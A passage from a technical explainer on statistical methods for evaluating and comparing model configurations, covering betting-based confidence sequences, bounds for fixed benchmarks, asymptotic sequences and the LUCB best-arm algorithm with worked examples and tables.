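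With 950 right answers out of 1,000 and α = 0.01, the interval runs from 0.916 to 0.974. It extends further below 0.95 than above it because the variance is larger closer to 0.5. With all 1,000 answers right, its lower end is 0.989, compared with 0.944 for the normal mixture. The table gives half the width of each interval at 1,000 questions. The first two rows use the best λ for that sample size and accuracy, and the last two can be computed without knowing the accuracy.

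| Construction (α = 0.01) | 72% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, single λ | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Empirical-Bernstein, single λ | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| Normal mixture | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.056 | 0.029 |

The Kullback–Leibler bound can be extended to graded scores, because no distribution on the range from 0 to 1 varies more than right-or-wrong scores with the same mean. Graded scores usually vary much less, but the extended bound does not use their lower variance to narrow the interval.

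### Betting on each candidate mean

Betting intervals cover both kinds of score. As before, each candidate mean m has its own process, which is now the wealth in a game that would be fair if m were the true mean. Wealth starts at 1, and each new score updates it:

Wₙ(m) = Wₙ₋₁(m)·(1 + λₙ·(Xₙ − m)).

The bet λₙ must be predictable, and it must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that the wealth never goes negative. A positive bet increases the wealth when the score exceeds m. The evaluator rejects m once the wealth in the game for m reaches 1/α.

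A good bet makes wealth grow quickly when m is wrong. If the true mean is μ and the variance σ², the expected growth in the logarithm of wealth is roughly λ(μ − m) − λ²(σ² + (μ − m)²)/2. This is largest at λ = (μ − m)/(σ² + (μ − m)²). The evaluator knows neither μ nor σ², so the bet uses the current guess g and a running variance estimate v:

λ = (g − m)/(v + (g − m)²).

This is one of several strategies in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For example, a configuration's first three graded answers might score 0.9, 1.0 and 0.3, with g and v starting at 0.5 and 0.25. After i scores, v is (¼ + Vᵢ)/(i + 1).

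| Question | g and v beforehand | Score | Bet against m = 0.5 | Wealth | Bet against m = 0.2 | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.250 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.205 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.167 | 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 3.39 |

On the second question, the factor for m = 0.5 is 1 + 0.82 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.41. The third score is below 0.5, so the wealth in that game loses most of its gain, while the wealth in the game against 0.2 still grows a little. At α = 0.01, the wealth in a game must reach 100 to exclude its candidate, so both candidates remain in the interval.

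The Kullback–Leibler interval is a betting interval in which the bet after s right answers out of n is λ = (p − m)/(m(1 − m)), where p = (s + 1)/(n + 2). A right answer then multiplies wealth by p/m and a wrong one by (1 − p)/(1 − m), and the product of these factors is the likelihood ratio above. Betting has a larger advantage when scores are graded. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tested a skewed distribution with mean 0.25 and variance about 0.0046, less than a fiftieth of the variance that Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Their betting intervals were narrower than both the Hoeffding and the empirical-Bernstein intervals because they adapt to the asymmetry as well as to the small variance.

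Betting intervals have no closed formula, so programs usually test a grid of candidate means. Hsu and Shekhar warn that the grid version is not in general a valid confidence sequence, since the true mean may lie between two grid points. If the surviving candidates are known to form an interval, the evaluator can restore the guarantee by extending that interval to the nearest rejected grid point on each side. Some betting strategies, including the one in the table, can in rare cases leave a gap among the surviving candidates, and finding the ends of the set then takes more care.

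### Benchmarks with a fixed number of questions

If a configuration answers all N questions in a benchmark, and would get the same score on each if asked again, the evaluator knows its average on that benchmark exactly. Its mean score over the wider population of questions remains uncertain. For two configurations like A and B whose answers are independent, B would outscore A on about 8% of randomly drawn 500-question benchmarks, although A is better over the population. An evaluator who tests every question still can't tell whether the benchmark is one of these.

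The relevant average depends on the claim. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) targets the benchmark average, because curated benchmarks often include adversarial and unusual questions and may not represent what users ask. With this target, only the choice of questions is random. An evaluator who wants to claim more than a leaderboard position needs the population mean and has to assume that the benchmark is a random sample from the population.

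For the benchmark average, the evaluator can draw questions at random without replacement. Suppose a configuration has answered 400 of 500 questions and got 380 right. Whatever happens next, its benchmark average will lie between 380/500 = 0.76 and 480/500 = 0.96. A candidate average of 0.90 means 450 right answers in all, so only 70 of the remaining 100 could be right. In general, a candidate m implies that the unasked questions have the average

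mₙ = (N·m − (X₁ + … + Xₙ₋₁))/(N − n + 1).

The evaluator bets against mₙ instead of m. In the example, this means betting against an average of 0.70 for a configuration that has been scoring 0.95, so wealth grows quickly and the evaluator soon rejects the candidate. The evaluator can also discard any candidate whose mₙ falls outside [0, 1]. After n questions the surviving candidates span at most (N − n)/N, so the interval shrinks to a single point after all N questions. The gain is small early on. Drawing without replacement reduces the standard error of the sample mean by about 5% after a tenth of the questions and by 29% after half.

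### Using other models to choose questions

A question that every earlier model answered correctly reveals little about a new model, which will probably answer it correctly too. Wu and colleagues fit a statistical model to older models' records, giving each model and each question a short list of numbers whose products predict the chance of a correct answer. Their method matched the interval width of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer queries. However, its intervals have only approximate coverage and require a budget fixed in advance, so they do not allow early stopping. A simple exact interval for the same method would have a radius of 1.57 after 1,200 queries, which is larger than the whole scale.

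Hsu and Shekhar use the same predictions to build intervals that stay valid at any stopping time. In each round, their method draws question i with probability qᵢ and observes whether the answer is right (Z = 1) or wrong (Z = 0). It then computes

Φ = (average prediction over all N questions) + (Z − predictionᵢ)/(N·qᵢ).

Dividing by qᵢ corrects for drawing some questions more often than others, so the expected value of Φ is the benchmark average even when the predictions are poor. The evaluator bets on Φ instead of on a single score.

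Uneven sampling requires smaller bets, because a rarely drawn question can give Φ an extreme value and the wealth must never become negative. Under uniform sampling, the largest allowed bet against m = 0.5 is 0.67. If the least likely question has a twentieth of its uniform probability, the limit falls to 0.05. Hsu and Shekhar also test a likelihood-ratio method that avoids this restriction, but its performance drops more when the predictions are wrong.

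Hsu and Shekhar's experiments used simulated answers to 500 questions and compared the number of queries needed to reach widths from 0.05 to 0.15. No way of choosing questions was best in every setting, and uniform sampling with betting was competitive in all five main settings. The results are plotted, with no figure for the overall reduction in queries. Each setting was run only sixteen times, too few to confirm 95% coverage. There is little reason to expect older records to help much when a new model differs from its predecessors. The method may also draw the same question twice, so its interval need not shrink to a single point after N queries.

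*CELEUS* (Zhou et al., 2026) reports larger savings of a different kind. Its method draws questions without replacement and uses a small model, the surrogate, to estimate the score of every question it has not yet checked. It favours questions where the surrogate is likely to be wrong and applies the same correction for unequal probabilities. The evaluator splits the starting wealth between a game that bets on a higher average and one that bets on a lower average.

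The experiments measured how many labels it took to narrow a 95% interval to a width of 0.05. The table gives medians over six pairs of surrogate and target models, with fifty runs for each pair.

| Benchmark | Questions available | Standard betting | New method, no surrogate, uniform draws | Full method | Saving over standard betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
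| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

The method achieved more than half of each saving without the surrogate or the guided choice of questions. Adding both cut the remaining labels by 18%, 37% and 30%. The method needs fewer labels, meaning correct answers or human judgments, but it must first run the target model and the surrogate on every available question. It therefore suits an evaluator whose main expense is grading, and saves little if most of the money goes to generating answers, as with a long agent run.

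These intervals cover the population mean, so Zhou and colleagues widen them by √(ln(2/α₂)/(2N)) on each side, where α₂ is the share of the error level allotted to the difference between benchmark and population. The correction depends on N and does not shrink as the evaluator checks more questions. With α₂ = 0.025, as in the experiments, it is 0.004 for MMLU's 115,700 questions but 0.066 for a benchmark of 500. A benchmark with fewer than about 3,500 questions cannot give an interval as narrow as 0.05, even if the evaluator checks every question.

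A method that adapts to the data is guaranteed to stay within its error limit only if the proof accounts for the adaptation. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, regroups the questions as results arrive. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, it missed the true value at its stopping time in 16.1% of runs, although its stated limit was 5%. The betting methods missed it in 2% to 3% of runs.

### Asymptotic confidence sequences

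The betting and empirical-Bernstein guarantees hold at every sample size, but the evaluator must know the range of the scores. An asymptotic confidence sequence does not require a known range, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. It estimates the variance from the data and relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many scores are approximately normal. The evaluator chooses a burn-in time b, the minimum number of observations before stopping is allowed. As b grows, the probability that the sequence ever misses the true value from b onwards has a limit of at most α. For any particular b, such as 100, this probability may exceed α, and the theorem does not bound the excess.

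In return, the intervals are usually narrower, and they work for quantities without a known maximum, such as the cost of an agent run. The burn-in gives the normal approximation and the variance estimate time to become accurate, and how long that takes depends on the scores. For example, a configuration with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of answering all of its first 100 questions correctly. The estimated variance is then zero, and an interval whose radius is a multiple of the estimated standard deviation shrinks to the single point 1, which excludes the true accuracy of 0.99.

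*Exploration in the Limit* (Cho and Kallus, 2026) applies this approach to finding the best configuration. Its procedure tests whether each configuration is the best by comparing its mean score with a weighted average of the others' means. If the configuration is the best, that average cannot exceed its own mean. The procedure chooses the weights that make any difference easiest to distinguish from noise, and removes the configuration once a lower bound on the others' average minus its own mean rises above zero. After the burn-in, the procedure stops when one configuration remains. It can also reduce noise by predicting scores from contexts, which are facts known before each test, such as a question's subject.

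The experiments allowed an error of 10% and used a burn-in of 100. One problem had four configurations with means from 0.40 to 0.50, and the other had five with means from 0.18 to 0.30. With right-or-wrong scores and no contexts, the procedure needed about as many samples as the best existing methods. With graded scores, which vary less, it needed up to 25% fewer. With contexts, it needed up to 33% fewer than an existing method that also uses them. No method erred in more than 2% of runs, so the weaker guarantee did no visible harm. But all the means were well below the near-perfect accuracies where a normal approximation is least reliable. Cho and Kallus warn that their method may do worse than existing ones in short experiments that need exact guarantees.

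Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, narrow the intervals further by limiting how long they must hold. A confidence horizon holds from b to Δ·b observations, with b and Δ chosen in advance by the evaluator. Its simplest version has a radius of c·σ̂/√n, where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation. For 95% coverage, c is 1.96 when Δ = 1, which allows a single look, and about 2.6 when Δ = 3, compared with about 3.0 for the normal mixture at its tightest point. The method extends the stricter thresholds for planned looks, such as McPherson's, to continuous monitoring within the window.

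In a simulated experiment with six configurations and a window from 500 to 1,500 observations, the intervals of the top two separated at about 800. Asymptotic confidence sequences never separated them. This was a single run, and each interval had its own 5% error level. A joint guarantee for all six would require wider intervals and therefore later stopping. In a separate test with a skewed distribution, coverage became accurate at a burn-in of around 100.

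Both methods choose the next configuration at random, and their theory requires every configuration to keep a reasonable chance of selection. An algorithm that picks the next configuration by a fixed rule does not meet this condition, so its user cannot simply replace exact intervals with asymptotic ones.

### Which bound for which score

| Scores and target | Suitable bound |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong, mean over a wider population | Kullback–Leibler |
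| Graded between 0 and 1 | Betting, or empirical-Bernstein if a formula is needed |
| Right or wrong, accuracy near 50% | Normal mixture, which is simpler and about as narrow |
| Average on a fixed benchmark | Betting without replacement |
| Answers cheap, grading expensive, large benchmark | Betting with a surrogate |
| No known range, long run | Asymptotic confidence sequence with a burn-in |
| No known range, fixed maximum length | Confidence horizon |

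The evaluator has to choose one of the three intervals before seeing the scores, because computing all three and reporting the narrowest can raise the error probability to as much as 3α. If each interval is given α/3 instead, the evaluator can safely compute all three and report their overlap. At α = 0.01, this widens a Hoeffding-type radius by about 10%, which is worth accepting when the accuracy could turn out to be either 50% or 95%.

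## How LUCB chooses what to test and when to stop

An evaluator with a confidence sequence for every configuration still needs rules for choosing the next test and for stopping. The LUCB algorithm, from *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues, 2012), bases both rules on the lower bound of the leading configuration and the highest upper bound among the others. For a single best configuration and a tolerance ε, LUCB works as follows.

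1. Test every configuration once.
2. Find the leader, which has the highest sample mean, and the challenger, which has the highest upper bound among the rest.
3. Subtract the leader's lower bound from the challenger's upper bound. If the difference is less than ε, stop and return the leader.
4. Otherwise, test the leader and the challenger once each, update their intervals, and go back to step 2.

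Step 3 is the separation rule. With ε = 0, the run stops only when the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others. With a positive ε, the run can stop while the intervals still overlap by up to ε, and an answer counts as correct if its mean score is within ε of the best.

A positive tolerance also ensures that the run ends. The leader's sample mean is at least as high as the challenger's, so the difference in step 3 is at most the sum of their radii. It falls below ε once both radii are below ε/2. If ε = 0 and two configurations tie for the highest true mean, LUCB runs forever unless an interval misses its true mean.

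LUCB is named after the algorithm it developed from, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which always tests the configuration with the highest upper bound. UCB suits problems like Robbins's coin game. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses LUCB to choose an algorithm's parameter settings because only the final choice matters there. Jamieson and Nowak point out that when there are two configurations, LUCB tests both equally often, as one would to compare them, whereas UCB tends to test the better one far more.

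The original algorithm finds the best m configurations. It puts the m configurations with the highest sample means in one group and the rest in another, then tests the one with the lowest lower bound in the first group and the one with the highest upper bound in the second. With m = 1, the first group contains only the leader.

### Why a wrong answer requires a missed interval

Let Lᵢ and Uᵢ be the current lower and upper bounds of configuration i. Suppose LUCB stops and returns a configuration b whose mean is more than ε below μ₁. Configuration 1 is then among the rest, so its upper bound is no higher than the challenger's. If the intervals of configurations 1 and b both contained their true means, then

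μ₁ ≤ U₁ < L_b + ε ≤ μ_b + ε.

The middle inequality is the separation rule. Together, the inequalities imply that μ_b is within ε of μ₁, which contradicts the assumption. The answer can therefore be wrong only if at least one interval does not contain its true mean. With α = δ/K for each configuration, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ.

The error limit holds however the evaluator chooses the tests, provided that the evaluator chooses each configuration before seeing the question. The evaluator may, for example, run tests in batches of fifty, leave out a model while its provider is offline, or check the separation rule only once an hour. A poor sampling rule requires more tests but does not make the answer less reliable.

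LUCB deliberately separates correctness from the number of samples needed. It replaced Adapt, an earlier algorithm by two of the same researchers, after Gergely Neu pointed out that Adapt lacked the guarantee they had claimed for it. The separation also lets LUCB's stopping rule be added to other fixed-confidence algorithms. Jamieson and Nowak do this by giving half of δ to the algorithm's own stopping rule and half to LUCB's, and stopping as soon as either rule is met.

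The proof needs only the upper bound of configuration 1 and the lower bounds of the others to hold, because a wrong answer requires either U₁ to fall below μ₁ or the lower bound of some other configuration to rise above its mean. These are K events, one per configuration, so each configuration needs only one-sided coverage at level δ/K.

This permits slightly narrower intervals. In the stitched boundary, the evaluator can use the one-sided constant, 5.2, instead of the two-sided constant, 10.4. *Best-Arm Identification in Correlated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gupta, Joshi and Yağan, 2021) uses 5.2 but wrongly describes the result as a two-sided interval. The error limit for the chosen configuration still holds. An evaluator who also wants to publish intervals for all the mean scores needs the two-sided constant.

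### Why the leader and the challenger are worth testing

The separation rule compares the leader's lower bound with the challenger's upper bound. Testing a third configuration can affect this comparison only if that configuration becomes the new leader or challenger, so the direct way to end the run is to test the current leader and challenger while their bounds overlap.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues formalize this intuition in a lemma. Let c be the midpoint between the two highest means, (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, which is 0.70 in the running example. A's mean lies above c and all the others lie below it, so A is separated from the rest if every interval lies on the correct side of c. They call a configuration "needy" if its interval contains c and has a radius greater than ε/2. By the lemma, if no interval lies entirely on the wrong side of c and the run has not stopped, the leader or the challenger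 is needy.

The proof is easiest with ε = 0. Suppose that neither the leader's interval nor the challenger's contains c. Four cases are possible.

- The leader's interval is above c and the challenger's is below. The two are then separate, and the run has already stopped.
- Both intervals are above c. Only A has a mean above c, so the other configuration's interval is on the wrong side.
- Both intervals are below c. No other configuration outside the lead has a higher upper bound than the challenger, so every interval is below c, including A's, which is on the wrong side.
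- The leader's interval is below c and the challenger's is above. The challenger would then have the higher sample mean, which contradicts the definition of the leader.

Every case contradicts an assumption, so at least one of the two intervals contains c. Each round therefore tests at least one configuration that still needs testing. The evaluator does not know c and cannot tell which configuration that is, which is a good reason to test both.

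Every configuration stops being needy after enough tests. As long as its interval contains its true mean, the interval cannot reach c once the radius is less than half the distance from that mean to c. E, which is 0.20 below the midpoint, needs a radius below 0.10. C needs one below 0.05, and A and B, each 0.02 from the midpoint, need one below 0.01. Researchers bound the number of rounds LUCB takes by adding up the tests that each configuration needs.

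Choosing tests based on the scores so far can take fewer samples than fixing the proportions in advance, even when those proportions are calculated from the true means. Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017), in *The Simulator*, compared LUCB with an "oracle" that fixed its proportions this way. The task was to find the best five configurations, which had means of 0.75, while all the others had means of 0.25. Scores were normally distributed with variance one, and both methods used the same stopping rule. With 1,000 configurations, the oracle needed about 1.7 times as many samples as LUCB, and testing all configurations equally needed about 3.5 times as many. When there are many configurations, a few will by chance score well above their true means. LUCB directs extra tests to those few, but the oracle cannot, because its proportions do not depend on the scores.

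### Three rounds of the running example

After the first few hundred tests, one more barely changes an interval, so suppose each round tests the leader and the challenger on 100 questions each. The evaluator uses the normal mixture tuned for 1,000 questions, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0. Partway through the run, A has answered 278 of 400 questions correctly, B 284 of 400, C 126 of 200, D 54 of 100 and E 49 of 100. The table shows the intervals at the start of each round.

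| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604–0.786 | 0.619–0.801 | 0.494–0.766 | 0.325–0.755 | 0.275–0.705 |
| 2 | 0.629–0.791 | 0.615–0.777 | 0.494–0.766 | 0.325–0.755 | 0.275–0.705 |
| 3 | 0.638–0.785 | 0.615–0.762 | 0.494–0.766 | 0.325–0.755 | 0.275–0.705 |
| 4 | 0.644–0.779 | 0.615–0.762 | 0.506–0.720 | 0.325–0.755 | 0.275–0.705 |

In round 1, B leads with a sample mean of 0.710, although A's true accuracy is higher. A has the highest upper bound among the other configurations, so it is the challenger. The difference between A's upper bound and B's lower bound is 0.786 − 0.619 = 0.167, so the run continues. A answers 77 of its next 100 questions correctly and B answers 64, so A now leads by 0.710 to 0.696.

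In round 2, A is the leader and B the challenger, and the difference is 0.147. A gets another 72 answers right and B gets another 65. B's upper bound drops to 0.762, just below C's.

C is therefore the challenger in round 3, even though its sample mean is 0.630 and B's is 0.688. C has answered only 200 questions, so its interval is still wide. The difference is now 0.128. C then answers 58 of its 100 new questions correctly, which lowers its upper bound to 0.720, and B becomes the challenger again in round 4. The difference is then 0.118, so the run is still far from stopping.

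D and E received no tests in these rounds because their sample means are so low that, even with wide intervals, their upper bounds stay below the challenger's. D will become the challenger once B's upper bound falls below 0.755. After the first step, the leader receives half of all tests, and the rest go to whichever other configuration has the highest upper bound at the time.

### The LUCB1 radius and its replacements

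LUCB works with any valid set of intervals. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues give the name LUCB1 to the version with the radius

r = √( ln(5Kt⁴/(4δ)) / (2u) ),

where u is the number of times the evaluator has tested the configuration and t is the number of the current round. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to every possible pair of u and t. For one pair, the probability of a miss on a given side is at most exp(−2ur²) = 4δ/(5Kt⁴). In round t, u can take at most t values, so the probability for the whole round is at most 4δ/(5Kt³). The sum of 1/t³ over all rounds is about 1.202, which gives a total of 0.96·δ/K, just within the limit of δ/K.

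With K = 5, δ = 0.05, u = 1,000 and t = 3,000, the logarithm is 36.9 and LUCB1's radius is about 0.136. The normal mixture's radius is 0.056 at the same number of tests, and LUCB1 needs roughly six times as many tests to reach it. LUCB1's radius is also wider than the 0.098 given by a union bound over sample sizes, because its proof counts the same sample mean again in every round in which u does not change.

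An evaluator can replace this radius with a modern confidence sequence without changing the correctness proof, which requires only that the intervals contain the true means at all times. Narrower intervals separate sooner, which shortens the run. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on the task of finding the best of 18 genres in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The table gives the average number of samples for LUCB and for racing, another name for successive elimination.

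| Confidence bound | Racing | LUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Early bound for each method | 577,209 | 219,510 |
| Early iterated-logarithm bound | 120,499 | 90,523 |
| Kullback–Leibler bound | 147,780 | 81,154 |
| Stitched bound of Howard and colleagues | 82,505 | 62,533 |

Better bounds cut LUCB's samples by 72% and racing's by 86%. With the stitched bound in both, switching from racing to LUCB saved a further 24%. An evaluator with an old implementation should therefore replace the bound before changing the sampling rule. These figures come from one dataset, but *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2021) reports a similar result from a simulation of a different problem. There, the tighter confidence sequence accounted for most of the method's advantage over earlier ones, and the LUCB-style choice of tests accounted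 for a smaller but noticeable part.

### Related algorithms

Several other algorithms change one or more parts of LUCB: the sampling rule, the stopping rule, or the way they divide δ.

| Algorithm | Tests next | Stops when | Error level of each bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination | Every surviving configuration | One configuration survives | δ/K |
| LUCB | Leader and challenger | Their intervals separate | δ/K |
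| KL-LUCB | Leader and challenger | Their Kullback–Leibler intervals separate | δ/K |
| LUCB++ | Leader and challenger | Their intervals separate | δ/(2(K − 1)) for lower bounds, δ/2 for upper bounds |
| lil'UCB | Highest upper bound | One configuration has, typically, nine times as many tests as all the others together | Not divided by K |
| QLUCB | Highest lower bound, and highest upper bound among the rest | Their intervals for a quantile separate | δ/K |

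*Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013) introduced KL-LUCB, which is LUCB with Kullback–Leibler intervals. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) tested a related algorithm on readers' ratings of entries in the *New Yorker* caption contest, which receives about 5,000 captions a week. The Kullback–Leibler bound performed about as well as Hoeffding-type bounds in a contest where the best caption had a mean rating of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and markedly better in one where the best caption had a mean of 0.80.

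Simchowitz and colleagues' LUCB++ takes advantage of the one-sided proof. Of the K dangerous events, one concerns the best configuration's upper bound, and the other K − 1 concern the remaining configurations' lower bounds. If every upper bound has error level a and every lower bound has error level b, the probability of a wrong answer is at most a + (K − 1)·b. LUCB++ sets a = δ/2 and b = δ/(2(K − 1)), which makes this limit equal to δ. The evaluator doesn't need to know which configuration is best, because all upper bounds use a and all lower bounds use b.

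This split keeps the upper bounds from widening as the number of configurations grows. With five configurations, it only slightly reduces the sum of the leader's and the challenger's stitched radii after 1,000 tests each, from 0.135 to 0.133. With 1,000 configurations, the sum falls from 0.171 to 0.152, which would save about a fifth of the tests for that pair. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, LUCB needed 1.5 times as many samples as LUCB++ with 1,000 configurations and 2.1 times as many with 100,000. With ten, the two needed about the same number, as expected. When the task is to select five of ten configurations, both algorithms give every bound the same level, δ/10.

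*lil' UCB* (Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues, 2013) uses a different stopping rule. Its algorithm, named after the law of the iterated logarithm, always tests the configuration with the highest upper bound, computed with an enlarged radius. It stops when one configuration has received more than a set multiple of the tests given to all the others combined. With the suggested settings, the radius is twice the ordinary one and the multiple is nine.

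The number nine comes from comparing the radii of two configurations. Let r₁ and rᵢ be the ordinary radii of the best configuration and a worse configuration i, and let μ₁ and μᵢ be their true means. The algorithm tests i only if i has the higher enlarged upper bound. When both ordinary intervals contain their true means, i's enlarged bound is at most μᵢ + 3rᵢ and the best configuration's is at least μ₁ + r₁. Since μ₁ > μᵢ, it follows that 3rᵢ > r₁. A radius shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of tests, so i can have at most about nine times as many tests as the best configuration, and therefore at most about nine times as many as all the others combined.

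This version of the argument works only if all K intervals hold, so it would still require dividing δ by K. Jamieson and colleagues avoid the division with a longer proof that also counts the tests of the other configurations. However, the δ in their formula differs from the actual error limit. The conversion that Jamieson and Nowak use sets δ to about 0.000055 to guarantee an error of at most 5%. The method also gives the winner at least 90% of all tests, whereas LUCB gives the leader about half. This tends to make the method slower than LUCB in practice, despite its better theoretical dependence on K.

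QLUCB, from Howard and Ramdas, compares quantiles instead of means. An evaluator who cares about an agent's worst runs might compare the tenth percentile of graded scores. The leader is the configuration with the highest lower bound for the chosen quantile. If several of the others tie for the highest upper bound, the algorithm tests all the tied configurations. The tolerance applies to the quantile's level, so with ε = 0.025, any percentile from the 7.5th to the 12.5th may count as the tenth. In simulations with ten configurations, QLUCB needed at most a fifth as many samples as two earlier methods. It is of little use for right-or-wrong scores. For example, A and B both have a median score of 1 because each answers more than half of its questions correctly.

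### What elimination risks and what it saves

Successive elimination, which discards a configuration once its upper bound falls below another's lower bound, has the same error limit as LUCB. It cannot discard the best configuration while all the intervals contain their true means, because the best configuration's upper bound is then at least μ₁ and no lower bound is higher than μ₁.

Elimination is risky in the small share of runs in which an interval misses the true mean. If A starts badly and the evaluator discards it, no later result can bring it back. Any answer the run returns will then be wrong, and the run may also become very long. Suppose the running example had a sixth configuration, F, with the same mean as B. Without A, the evaluator would have to wait for B and F to separate, which may never happen. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues give the length of such runs as a reason to avoid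 elimination, since even rare ones can dominate the average.

LUCB1 protects against this by including t in its radius. The interval of an untested configuration slowly widens each round, so an unlucky A would eventually become the challenger again. Replacing the LUCB1 radius with a confidence sequence removes this protection, because the interval then changes only when the configuration is tested. If A's upper bound became stuck at 0.60 while B and F stayed near 0.68, LUCB would test only B and F. The error limit still holds, but Jamieson and Nowak note that their analysis of LUCB with such intervals does not bound the average number of tests. A positive ε ends these runs, since LUCB can then stop while the intervals of B and F still overlap.

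Adding elimination to LUCB saves few tests. A configuration whose upper bound is below another's lower bound cannot be the leader, and it cannot be the challenger before the run stops, so LUCB would not test it next anyway. Gupta and colleagues report that a version of LUCB with elimination has the same guarantee and performs similarly. Successive elimination needs more tests than LUCB because it divides them equally among the remaining configurations. Until C is eliminated, it receives as many tests as A and B. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan also found strong evidence in favour of adaptive sampling over racing.

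Discarding a model saves other resources, because the evaluator can shut down its server, free its memory or end a paid subscription. Equal testing also lets the evaluator plan large parallel batches, whereas LUCB in its basic form waits for two results before choosing the next pair. If running each model has a high fixed cost, these savings may be worth more than the additional tests. An evaluator who uses LUCB can get some of both benefits by testing in batches and shutting down only configurations that have fallen far behind.

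## How the gap sets the number of tests

A LUCB run ends when the leader's interval lies above all the others. Once the sample means are close to the true means, this happens when the radii of the top two configurations add up to less than the gap between them. A configuration's radius shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n tests, so halving the gap about quadruples the number of tests needed. If the top two are exactly tied, no number of tests is enough, so an evaluator who wants the run to be certain to end must accept a weaker answer than a single best configuration.

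### Fitting two radii into the gap

Suppose two configurations lie a distance Δ apart, each has had n tests, and their sample means equal their true means. With ε = 0, the separation rule requires

r(n) + r(n) < Δ,

so each radius must be below Δ/2. With the stitched radius from Howard and colleagues at α = 0.01, this becomes

n > 2.89·( ln ln(n/2) + 5.00 ) / Δ².

The expression in brackets grows only from 6.8 at 1,000 tests to 7.4 at 100,000, so n is almost proportional to 1/Δ². A and B are 0.04 apart, so each needs about 13,000 tests before A's lower bound and B's upper bound meet at the midpoint, 0.70.

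The other configurations need far fewer tests, partly because A's interval is already narrow by then. C lies 0.12 below A, and its upper bound only has to fall below A's lower bound, which ends up near 0.70. A radius of 0.10 is therefore enough for C, whereas it would need a radius of 0.06 if both intervals were equally wide.

| Configuration | Mean score | Radius needed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
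| A | 0.72 | 0.02 | 12,960 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.02 | 12,960 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 480 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.15 | 210 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.20 | 120 |
| Total | | | about 26,700 |

Testing all five equally often until A and B separate would take about 64,800 tests. Successive elimination would take about 28,400, only 6% more than LUCB. It tests C 1,380 times, compared with 480 for LUCB, but most of the tests are of A and B under either method. The choice of bound matters more in this example, since the normal mixture tuned for 1,000 questions would reduce LUCB's total to about 18,100.

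A real run can differ from these counts in two ways. LUCB gives half of all tests to the leader, so A would receive about 13,400 and B about 12,600, though the total would barely change. Sample means also fluctuate, so a run may stop thousands of tests earlier or later.

### The complexity measure H

Researchers summarize the difficulty of a problem by adding up 1/gap² over all configurations:

H = 1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + … + 1/Δ_K².

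For every configuration except the best, Δᵢ is its gap to the best, μ₁ − μᵢ. For the best configuration this gap would be zero, so the formula uses its gap to the runner-up, Δ₁ = μ₁ − μ₂. The runner-up is the hardest configuration to distinguish from the best.

In the running example, A and B contribute 625 each to H, C contributes 69, D 35 and E 21, so H is about 1,375. The total of 26,700 tests is about 19 times H. This factor depends on the bound and on δ but cannot vary much with the means, because every configuration's distance from the midpoint is between half its Δᵢ and its full Δᵢ. With this stitched bound, the total is always roughly between 5 and 21 times H.

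Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues proved that with ε = 0 the expected number of tests for LUCB1 is below

292·H·ln(H/δ) + 16.

For the running example this is about 4.1 million, more than 150 times the count above. LUCB1's wide radius explains only a small part of the difference, because LUCB1 would stop after about 127,000 tests if the sample means stayed at their true values.

The rest comes from the proof, which assumes no progress in the first half of the rounds, counts only one useful test per round after that, and allows each configuration four times as many tests as its gap implies. The inequality that the proof needs already holds at about 304,000 rounds, or 608,000 tests. Replacing it with a simple formula that works for all values of K, H and δ raises the figure to 4.1 million. The bound shows how the number of tests changes with H and δ, but an evaluator should not use it to predict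 how many tests a run will take.

The factor ln H is also larger than necessary. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, describe later algorithms that stop, with high probability, within a constant times

Σ (1/Δᵢ²)·ln( (1/δ)·ln(1/Δᵢ) )

tests, where the sum runs over all configurations except the best. For a fixed δ, the extra factor now grows only like ln ln(1/Δᵢ), as in the stitched bound. Jamieson and colleagues showed that no algorithm can avoid this growth as the gap shrinks to zero. The constant in front is large, however, so at ordinary gaps the newer formula need not give a smaller number.

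### What changes the total

The next table repeats the calculation with one change at a time. "Equal testing" means testing every configuration as often as A and B.

| Change | A and B, each | All others together | LUCB total | Equal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,960 | 810 | 26,700 | 64,800 |
| B's mean is 0.70, so the gap is 0.02 | 52,900 | 690 | 106,500 | 264,500 |
| δ = 0.01 | 15,080 | 960 | 31,100 | 75,400 |
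| Five more configurations with mean 0.50 | 13,870 | 1,500 | 29,200 | 138,700 |
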